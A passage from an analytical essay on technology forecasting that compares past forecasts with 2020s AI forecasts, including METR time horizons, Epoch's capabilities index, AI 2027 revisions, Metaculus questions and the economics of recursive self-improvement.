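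Ruttan's own account suggests that nuclear power is not a general-purpose technology. He reports that safety, health and environmental concerns stopped its expansion by the end of the 1970s, and that the reactors of the 1960s were no longer commercially viable in the United States. He also doubted that nuclear power could cut costs enough to make electricity a leading source of growth again. His 2008 paper includes falling costs in the improvement criterion, yet a footnote still lists nuclear power as a general-purpose technology. If it is one, forecasters in 1974 could not have used the label to tell that their figures were too high.

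One possible explanation is that he treated nuclear power as a branch of electricity. In an earlier paper, Ruttan counts only five technologies and groups "nuclear energy and electric power" as one. Electricity easily meets the criteria, and a reactor is one of several ways to generate it. Ruttan remarks that the utilities thought of a reactor as "just another way to boil water", and from their customers' point of view they were right.

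Brauer's *Review article* (2007) criticised the research in Ruttan's book as too casual to support its conclusions. Ruttan's inclusion of nuclear power among general-purpose technologies is still a useful warning. He knew the theory well and was writing three decades after reactor orders had collapsed. If he could still include it, an enthusiast in 1974 could easily have done the same.

Ruttan is also one of the few experts to have used the idea to look ahead. In his 2001 book he argued that biotechnology would produce the most important new general-purpose technologies of the early twenty-first century. By 2008 he thought computing showed signs of approaching maturity, such as the supercomputer designer Seymour Cray failing to find a buyer for his latest machine. He expected American technology in the first half of the century to consist mostly of incremental improvements, because neither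 the armed forces nor private companies would pay for anything more radical.

Ruttan was too pessimistic about private companies, which have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. It is too early to judge what he wrote about biotechnology. He was unusually frank about the difficulty of forecasting. In 2006 he admitted that if he had been writing in the mid-1970s, he would have attached little or no importance to AI research, which the Defense Department had funded since the early 1960s. He would not have foreseen the internet either.

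### Does AI meet the criteria?

AI's strongest claim to being a general-purpose technology is its improvement. Its capabilities have grown quickly, and its price has fallen. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the price of using a model that matched the original ChatGPT on a standard test fell about 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. The falling price matters more to this claim than record test scores, because firms in other industries can only build products around a technology they can afford.

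The best-known evidence on the range of uses is *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues. They examined the tasks in American jobs and counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. They estimated that about 80 per cent of workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 per cent had at least half. The estimates rest on judgements by people and an AI model about what the technology could do, and some of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which sells such models.

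The results are also relevant to knock-on invention. With a language model alone, about 15 per cent of tasks could be done much faster, but with additional software the share rose to around half. Most of the potential gain therefore depended on products that other people still had to develop, much as the gains from electric motors depended on new factories.

Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2023) wanted a method that did not rely on hindsight, so they used job advertisements, which appear much sooner than patent citations. They compared the demand for skills in a range of emerging technologies and found that machine learning and related data science looked relatively likely to be general-purpose. Employers can follow fashion when they hire, but a job advertisement is some evidence that a firm is willing to pay for the skill.

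AI use was spreading quickly by 2025. In a survey by the US Census Bureau, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in autumn 2023 to nearly 10 per cent in August 2025. This figure includes both firms that have reorganised around AI and firms that occasionally use it to draft a letter, much as a count of factories using electricity would have included those that had just attached a motor to their old shafts.

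The evidence that AI raises productivity is good for particular tasks and much weaker for whole economies. Experiments have found gains in writing, programming and customer service. In one large call centre, staff with an AI assistant resolved about 15 per cent more enquiries an hour. But Humlum and Vestergaard, who studied 11 occupations in Denmark up to 2024, found that workers who used AI saved only about 3 per cent of their time on average, and that AI had no detectable effect on pay or hours. Their study covers a very early period, so it is weak evidence about what AI will eventually do.

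The Economist's *The AI boom* argues that AI meets all three criteria because many industries are adopting it, it keeps improving, and researchers use it in more and more fields. AI does seem to meet the improvement criterion, and it already has a far wider range of paying customers than nuclear power had in 1974. But it should still be an open question whether AI raises productivity across many industries, and whether it leads to many further inventions. There are promising examples of such inventions, including software that predicts the shapes of proteins, but their combined importance is hard to judge.

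It is also debatable whether AI is a separate technology for this purpose. Kishtainy treats it as distinct from information technology. But AI runs on computers, so David and Wright's worry about overlapping entries applies to it, as it does to nuclear power and electricity. If AI is the latest stage of computing, it may sustain computing's contribution to growth rather than add a new one.

### What passing would imply

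Even if AI meets every criterion, its effect could be small or enormous. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare three kinds of invention. An invention like the light bulb raises productivity growth while people are adopting it. The effect on growth then fades, but productivity stays at the higher level. One like the dynamo raises growth for longer because it leads to other inventions, and one like the microscope does so by making research more productive. They consider AI's future effect on productivity uncertain.

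A calculation by the economist Daron Acemoglu shows what AI might add if it turned out to be a light bulb. In a 2024 paper he estimated that about 20 per cent of work was exposed to AI, that firms could profitably automate 23 per cent of this within ten years, and that doing so would cut the cost of those tasks by 14.4 per cent. Multiplying the three figures gives

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or a rise in productivity of about two-thirds of 1 per cent over the whole decade. Each of the three figures is uncertain, and doubling all of them would give just over 5 per cent. The calculation leaves out new products and faster research, which are the things that would make AI a dynamo or a microscope. Someone who expects a much larger effect therefore has to rely mainly on knock-on invention, the criterion for which there is least evidence so far.

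The American experience with electricity suggests that a general-purpose technology needs several decades to take effect, and many writers apply this to AI. But the delay varied by country. Britain finished most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and its factories caught up with American ones within a few years, partly because they could adopt a technology that others had already worked out. AI users have a similar advantage because they already have computers and internet connections. They may still need years to reorganise their work around AI, as factory owners did with electric motors, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate how many.

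## How the AI forecasts of the 2020s are made and how they have scored

Many AI forecasters extend a curve, as Moore and the IAEA did. The most popular curve comes from METR, a research non-profit that estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople repost it constantly, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Other forecasters prefer the research institute Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score.

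### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the AI model attempt each task six times. Finally, it fits a curve to the results:

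ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If α is 3 and β is 0.6, the model has an even chance of success on a 32-minute task, because log₂(32) is 5 and the right-hand side is then zero. Its chance is 80 per cent or higher only for tasks of about six and a half minutes or less. Real models show a similar gap. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, first scored 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent.

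A two-hour horizon refers to the time people take to do a task, and models usually finish much faster. A model with that horizon may still fail at some two-hour tasks. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them. The people METR timed knew little of the background, so they resemble new employees more than experienced ones.

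METR (2026) put the 50 per cent horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. In May METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not give reliable values above 16 hours. If a model completes nearly every task, there are too few failures to show where its success rate falls to half. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on five of those, while the times for the other 26 are estimates.

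METR replaced this task set in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The new set has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some capabilities are still growing exponentially on it.

### How far to trust the hours

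The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blog post, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting the people who failed, whom METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR happened to time stronger people on the harder tasks, but the blogger had no data to check this.

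A doubling of the time horizon may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) let task difficulty rise unevenly with length instead of assuming a straight line. They found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But they worry that difficulty could flatten again or rise steeply among longer tasks, and that a forecaster extending the line would not know where this happens.

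METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its time-horizon data, because it has seen no slowing and the early part of an S-curve can't show where it will level off. Neither reason implies that the exponential growth will last.

### The choice of starting year

METR has published three doubling times for the same series, depending on the release date of the first model included. The table starts from 16 hours and projects two years ahead using each doubling time.

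| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 210 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 760 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 4,700 hours |

The first result is about five weeks of full-time work and the last is more than two years, a 22-fold difference. A forecaster who expects the recent pace to last uses the 89-day figure, but it is based on fewer models and less than two years of releases. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, runs its projections from both 2019 and 2023 and gives a range of dates for each. The ranges reflect which models happen to be in the sample, but not the possibility that METR's tasks are unrepresentative.

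The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because of the new tasks.

So far, forecasts based on faster trends have been more accurate. METR's first paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. The leading model of February 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. Doubling every seven months from there gives less than four hours by March 2026, and doubling every four months gives about nine and a half. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

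The paper also forecast that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month. A working month is about 167 hours, and even the slowest of the three trends rises from 16 hours to 167 by early 2028, two years earlier than the paper forecast. However, AI would then complete tidy test tasks of that length only 50 per cent of the time, and a company would want better results before relying on the work.

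### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Tests differ in difficulty, and few models have taken all of them. Epoch AI gets round this by estimating a capability C for every model, and a difficulty D and a slope a for every test, so that the formula

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

comes as close as possible to all the published results at once. Two models that have never taken the same test can still go on one scale, as long as other models link their tests. When models reach full marks on an old test, newer and harder ones carry the scale upwards, so the index doesn't run out of room as METR's old task set did.

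The disadvantage is that the units mean nothing by themselves. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On that scale GPT-4 scores about 126, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the top score has risen by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024.

People therefore convert points into hours. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which agrees with several readings of METR's own trend. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, applied a similar conversion to Anthropic's internal version of the index and estimated that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. But the rule comes from models that METR was able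 to measure, so using it beyond 16 hours means extrapolating the horizons of current models as well as future ones.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast to use time horizons. In its month-by-month scenario, AI takes over programming in March 2027 and AI research in August. The forecast assumes that each doubling of the horizon will take less time than the one before. Such a trend becomes vertical at a definite date, as Stine's speed curve did, but *AI 2027* gives a reason for the acceleration, which is that AI would speed up its own development.

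They have since revised their dates several times. At the end of 2025, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" was late 2029. The term means AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026 he moved the date to mid-2028, partly because METR's trend had become steeper (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). A new model had also impressed him enough to cut the 80 per cent horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

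No measurement can settle what the threshold should be. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called this a huge weakness of the method and conceded that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They estimate how quickly the speed-up minus one doubles, so a 1.5-fold speed-up becomes twofold after one doubling and threefold after two. This is closer to what they want to predict, but companies' speed-ups are much harder to measure than test results.

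The biggest revision came in November, after METR investigated AI research inside Anthropic. METR estimated that progress there was about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI caused most of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland's previous median was about 2030. Zvi himself puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent.

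A three-year change within three months shows how much these dates depend on the latest evidence. The change may be reasonable, since METR's report was important news, but outsiders cannot check all of the evidence because Anthropic had METR redact much of the report.

### How AI 2027 has scored

Early results fell behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In August 2025, forum users compared GPT-5 with it in a discussion under tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The scenario had models scoring 85 per cent that month on a test of fixing real software faults. The best score had risen from about 64 per cent when *AI 2027* came out to 75 per cent, about half the predicted gain. Another user read the authors' chart as putting the 80 per cent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, nearly ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes. The user doubted that any model would get there that year, and none did. Mythos Preview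 reached about four hours in early 2026, so the forecast was months too early.

In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that the quantities they had forecast were growing at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the scenario's superhuman programmer would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, which moves the date from March 2027 to about March 2028. They deserve credit for publishing numbers that could prove them wrong, but they graded their own work, and descriptive predictions are easier to grade generously than numerical ones.

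In November 2026 they judged that the speed-up at Anthropic put the world five months ahead of the scenario. This doesn't contradict the earlier grade, which compared scores and other figures for 2025, because the new judgment uses an estimate of how much AI was accelerating research in late 2026.

Others had expected less acceleration. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Kokotajlo, among the boldest forecasters in the field, had given only about a 4 per cent chance that benchmark trends would accelerate as they did.

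### Companies, panels and Metaculus

AI companies publish dates too. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks, if the trend in horizons holds. OpenAI's target is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is partly within its control.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Its demanding definition of artificial general intelligence requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

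Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of its users, has two questions on general AI. The easier one requires a single system that can pass a form of the Turing test, do well on two written tests and learn an old video game. The harder one requires a system that can pass a two-hour Turing test with tricky questioning and assemble a model car, so it also depends on robotics.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
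|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Tasks that take people weeks | 2027, if the trend holds |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | By March 2028 (target) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Easier question | August 2028 |
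| Metaculus, July 2026 | Harder question | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Better than top professionals in every desk job | 2050, if before 2100 |

The dates in the table run from 2027 to 2050, partly because the forecasts define their milestones differently. A company could automate its own research years before AI outperforms good lawyers, accountants and teachers at everything they do. Someone could therefore accept both the first date and the last, although most people who expect automated research in 2027 also think the other milestones would follow quickly.

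Panels have forecast AI test scores poorly, mostly by guessing too low. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had also given only about a 7 to 20 per cent chance to the results that models achieved on three standard tests. These errors aren't independent, because unexpectedly fast progress would cause all of them. But in 2026 the institute concluded that its current experts were again substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

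The Metaculus date for the easier question has instead moved later, from around the end of 2026 in spring 2023 to August 2028 in July 2026. The community was probably too optimistic, but the wording of the question also matters. It requires someone to test the same system on a particular kind of Turing test and an old video game, which AI companies have little reason to do. The date is therefore partly a forecast of when someone will run those tests.

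### Test scores and real work

A forecast of how AI will do on a test can be correct even when a forecast about work based on that test is wrong. METR warned of this from the start, writing in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled office work, such as a remote assistant's, and that the link between its measure and real-world impact was unclear. METR later found similar exponential growth in several other fields, but from very different starting levels.

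Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, forecast in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Anthropic reported that its own AI was writing just over 80 per cent of the code it adopted. Most firms use AI far less and were presumably well below that. The forecast was right about the direction but much too early, even for the company best placed to meet it.

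The best evidence on longer tasks comes from company records. Naam puts the 80 per cent horizon for research work at OpenAI and Google at about 16 minutes and 9 minutes respectively. Converting index scores into METR's hours gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times paid outsiders, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. The messiness of real work could explain the remaining factor of three or four. METR's newer tests also point to a weakness in judgement. When models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, the staff considered none of them useful.

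It is harder to say whether real work is following the trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, success rates rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to each month's two figures gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, close to the trend on METR's tests.

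On the same two curves, the 80 per cent horizon was about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so it hardly grew. These values are rough because they lie well outside the range of the figures they are based on, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon has grown much more slowly than the forecasts assumed. On METR's tests, however, the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates. A forecaster who extended the trend in OpenAI's 50 per cent horizon would expect AI to take on month-long research tasks within about three years, compared with about 15 years for the 80 per cent horizon.

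## Whether AI forecasts repeat the pattern and what would show it

For about twenty years, critics have warned that forecasts of computing and AI would prove wrong in the same way as forecasts of travel speed. The main reply is that AI may speed up its own development, which a faster aircraft could not do.

### Stross and "yesterday's future"

The science fiction writer Charles Stross compared computing with transport in *Shaping the future*, a 2007 talk to engineers in Munich. He pointed out that top travel speed had risen fastest between about 1920 and 1950 and levelled off after 1970. Around 1950, people expected the big changes to come from faster transport and hardly noticed computers. He thought computing in 2007 resembled transport in the 1930s, when everyone expected the next machines to be much faster. He called computers "yesterday's future" and expected the next big changes to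 come from cheap bandwidth and what people did with it.

He was also sceptical of runaway AI, which he compared to the progress of the Apollo years continuing until somebody built a time machine. Human-like AI was "still thirty years away today, just as it was in the 1950s".

Stross was right about bandwidth, since mobile internet probably changed daily life more in the following decade than faster processors did. But the AI boom runs on enormous numbers of processors, so he dismissed computers much too early. His estimate that AI was thirty years away reads more like an old joke than a forecast of a specific date. The joke is that AI always stays equally far off, and it has aged badly. Taken literally, though, his estimate gives 2037, which may turn out to be about right. It falls between the 2032 date for Metaculus's harder question and the 2050 date from the Forecasting Research Institute's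 experts.

Stross himself extrapolated the falling price of flash memory. Ten euros bought about one gigabyte in 2007, and he expected it to buy 100 gigabytes ten years later and 10,000 by 2027. Ten euros now buys very roughly 100 gigabytes, so the hundredfold increase took about twice as long as he expected.

### Brooks and the iPod

In an essay on mistaken predictions about AI, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) complained of "exponentialism" and gave three reasons why an exponential trend can fail. It can hit a physical limit, buyers can stop wanting more, or the process may never have been exponential.

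His example of the second reason is the iPod, whose memory stopped doubling once people could carry all their music. The memory in an iPod costing about $400 had doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the best iPhone had 256.

Brooks put AI under the third reason. Deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, had taken thirty years to work, and he called its success "an isolated event". No law governed how often such events would happen. His objection was fair in 2017, but it is weaker now that Epoch's index has risen fairly steadily for several years.

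One of his comparisons no longer holds. He wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, and took this as a sign that AI was far from improving AI. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that less than nine years later, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, up from under 5 per cent before the company previewed its coding tool in early 2025.

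Brooks had a stronger argument about how slowly people install new technology, and it holds even if the models keep improving. He regularly saw factories running decades-old equipment, and one big maker of factory controls told him that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years.

### AI as a normal technology

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build a framework around slow adoption. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, says they treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products people build with it, the early use of those products, and the longer process of adapting to them. Tests of a model measure only the first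 of these stages.

Forecasters of the family helicopter missed this difference between performance and extent of use. Aviation spread most after aircraft speeds had levelled off. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about the economy even if METR's trend continues for years.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the journalist Derek Thompson accepts their argument about jobs. He cites average economic growth, American unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. He disagrees with them about danger because, he says, AI systems develop abilities that their makers did not expect. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that they never relied on slow adoption to limit misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. A forecast of slow economic change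 is therefore no reason to expect slow change in areas such as cyberattacks.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct unless there is some future discontinuity. His introduction to the talk gives recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI, as an example. He told the audience that he was not losing sleep over it. Still, the boldest forecasters expect this exception to occur, so much of the disagreement is about how strongly AI can speed up AI research.

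### Who gains from high expectations

AI companies benefit from high expectations, which is a good reason to check their claims. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. Simple operating systems are also common student projects, so the agents might have copied one. The five co-authors still thought the demonstration added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

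Some forecasters have a motive to exaggerate AI's progress, but that alone does not show which way AI forecasts err. Dario Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90 per cent of code was too early, as one would expect from the head of an AI company. But the superforecasters, who had no such motive, greatly underestimated how well AI would do in mathematics.

Sceptics have motives too. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Narayanan and Kapoor are also turning it into a book, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, though a book advance is much smaller than an AI company's funding round.

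### How strong the feedback has to be

Most technologies feed back into their own development a little. For example, engineers have used computers to design chips for decades. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Tom Cunningham of METR, works out how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating by itself.

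Cunningham and colleagues start from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find ways to train an equally good model with less computing power. Suppose it doubles, and the better AI helps the same researchers, using the same chips, find 41 per cent more improvement each year. Because that improvement adds to a total twice as large, the percentage growth rate falls by about 29 per cent. Growth speeds up only if doubling the efficiency more than doubles the yearly improvement. They call this speeding up self-sustaining acceleration.

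Complete automation of research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because good ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The mathematician I. J. Good overlooked this in 1965, when he wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set one off.

Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × research effort gained per index point × response of the index to better algorithms > 1

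The first number is about 1, because efficiency has roughly tripled every year while researchers and the computing power for experiments have also tripled. The third is about 6.5, because making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about that many points to Epoch's index. The second must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

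Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real gain in productivity has been about 9 per cent a point. Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as productively with Claude in 2026, after a rise of 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out at about 9 per cent a point, compounded, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would make the gain only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

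The threshold is also uncertain. Another estimate they cite has efficiency growing tenfold a year. If that were right and everything else stayed the same, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. So "not yet self-sustaining" is only the most reasonable reading of poor data. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

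Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress substantially. At 9 per cent a point, the three numbers multiply to about 0.56, so each improvement leads to a second 0.56 times as large, a third 0.32 times as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original. If the supply of researchers and chips keeps growing, the loop could roughly double the pace of progress without becoming self-sustaining. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress was at about twice its historical rate fits this case as well as it fits one with stronger feedback.

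### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff writing code by hand until 2023, then pasting in snippets from chatbots, and then using agents that edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues collect figures from this and other company publications:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
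- In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for its models of 2025.
- At OpenAI, the share of research computing power that went to running coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months.

The companies measured all of this themselves. Lines of code are an especially weak measure, because AI makes it easy to write more of them. OpenAI's figure is better evidence, because the company gave up computing power it could have used for other work. However, the share may have started close to zero.

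Surveys of engineers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up their work or slows it down. In a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues (2025), experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, although their tasks took 19 per cent longer with it. The tools have improved greatly since then, but it is not obvious that people have become better at judging their own speed.

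AI agents have done less well in tests run outside the companies. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took about 16 hours of human work. METR then gave six AI models an already highly tuned version and up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

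*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI research agents to robots in an orchard. Many researchers think the agents can reach only the low fruit, meaning the easier improvements. If so, research would speed up for a while and then slow. Uneven progress could cause a similar spurt. If two steps in training each use half of the computing power and AI improves only one of them, the total computing power needed can fall by at most half.

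People who know the field disagree widely about what follows. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 per cent. Clark and the study were forecasting different events, so their estimates could both be reasonable.

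### The four marks applied to both sides

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* is a good short-timeline forecast to examine because it gives numbers. It predicts that each leading laboratory's effective "workforce", counting AI agents, will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, beginning within a year or two of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor can represent the sceptics.

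**Prominence** fits both, since both are about AI, the leading technology of the day.

**Bare rate** fits neither forecast very well. The short-timeline essay gives a reason for fast growth: AI is already improving quickly, and the new workers' only job will be to improve it further. But that reason doesn't determine how fast the growth will be. Growth from 5,000 to 200,000 is 40-fold, while the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, or 11-fold in two years. Companies would have to make up the difference by running agents with less computing power or giving them a bigger share of the chips, as OpenAI has begun to do. Narayanan and Kapoor extrapolate from the slow adoption of earlier technologies. They give good reasons, including regulation and the need to reorganise work, but these don't determine how many years adoption will take.

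**Takeover** is obvious in the short-timeline essay, which expects most of a laboratory's staff to be machines that never sleep. Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view. The list of their work in *At a glance* includes the essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*.

**Frozen rivals** is the hardest mark to apply to AI forecasts, because AI's main rival in research is people, whose unaided abilities change so little in ten years that treating them as fixed is fairly safe. Sceptics are more likely to treat AI itself as fixed, as Brooks did when he judged how far it was from doing research by what programs could do in 2017. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this by allowing for a discontinuity.

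The short-timeline forecast clearly shows two marks of the pattern and partly shows a third, while the sceptical forecast shows only one, prominence. The short-timeline forecast is therefore riskier, but Moore's forecast would also have looked risky in 1965.

### Seven trillion dollars in 2030

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). AI explains most of the growth, though some of the spending is for other purposes. The table compares spending that keeps growing by 77 per cent a year with American output, assuming that output starts at $32 trillion and grows by 4.5 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation.

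| Year | Capital spending of the four firms | Share of American output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 2% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 4% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 6% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 11% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 19% |

If the four firms' spending kept growing by 77 per cent a year, it would exceed the output of the whole American economy by 2034. They spend some of the money abroad, so its share of the American economy is only a rough measure of scale, but that growth rate almost certainly has to end before 2030. Spending is already about three times as large a share of the economy as NASA's budget was at the peak of Apollo.

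Spending could grow more slowly without collapsing. At 20 per cent a year, it would still reach $1.5 trillion in 2030, and chips would continue to improve. AI also has many paying customers, whereas Apollo had one. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, although investors still fund most of their spending.

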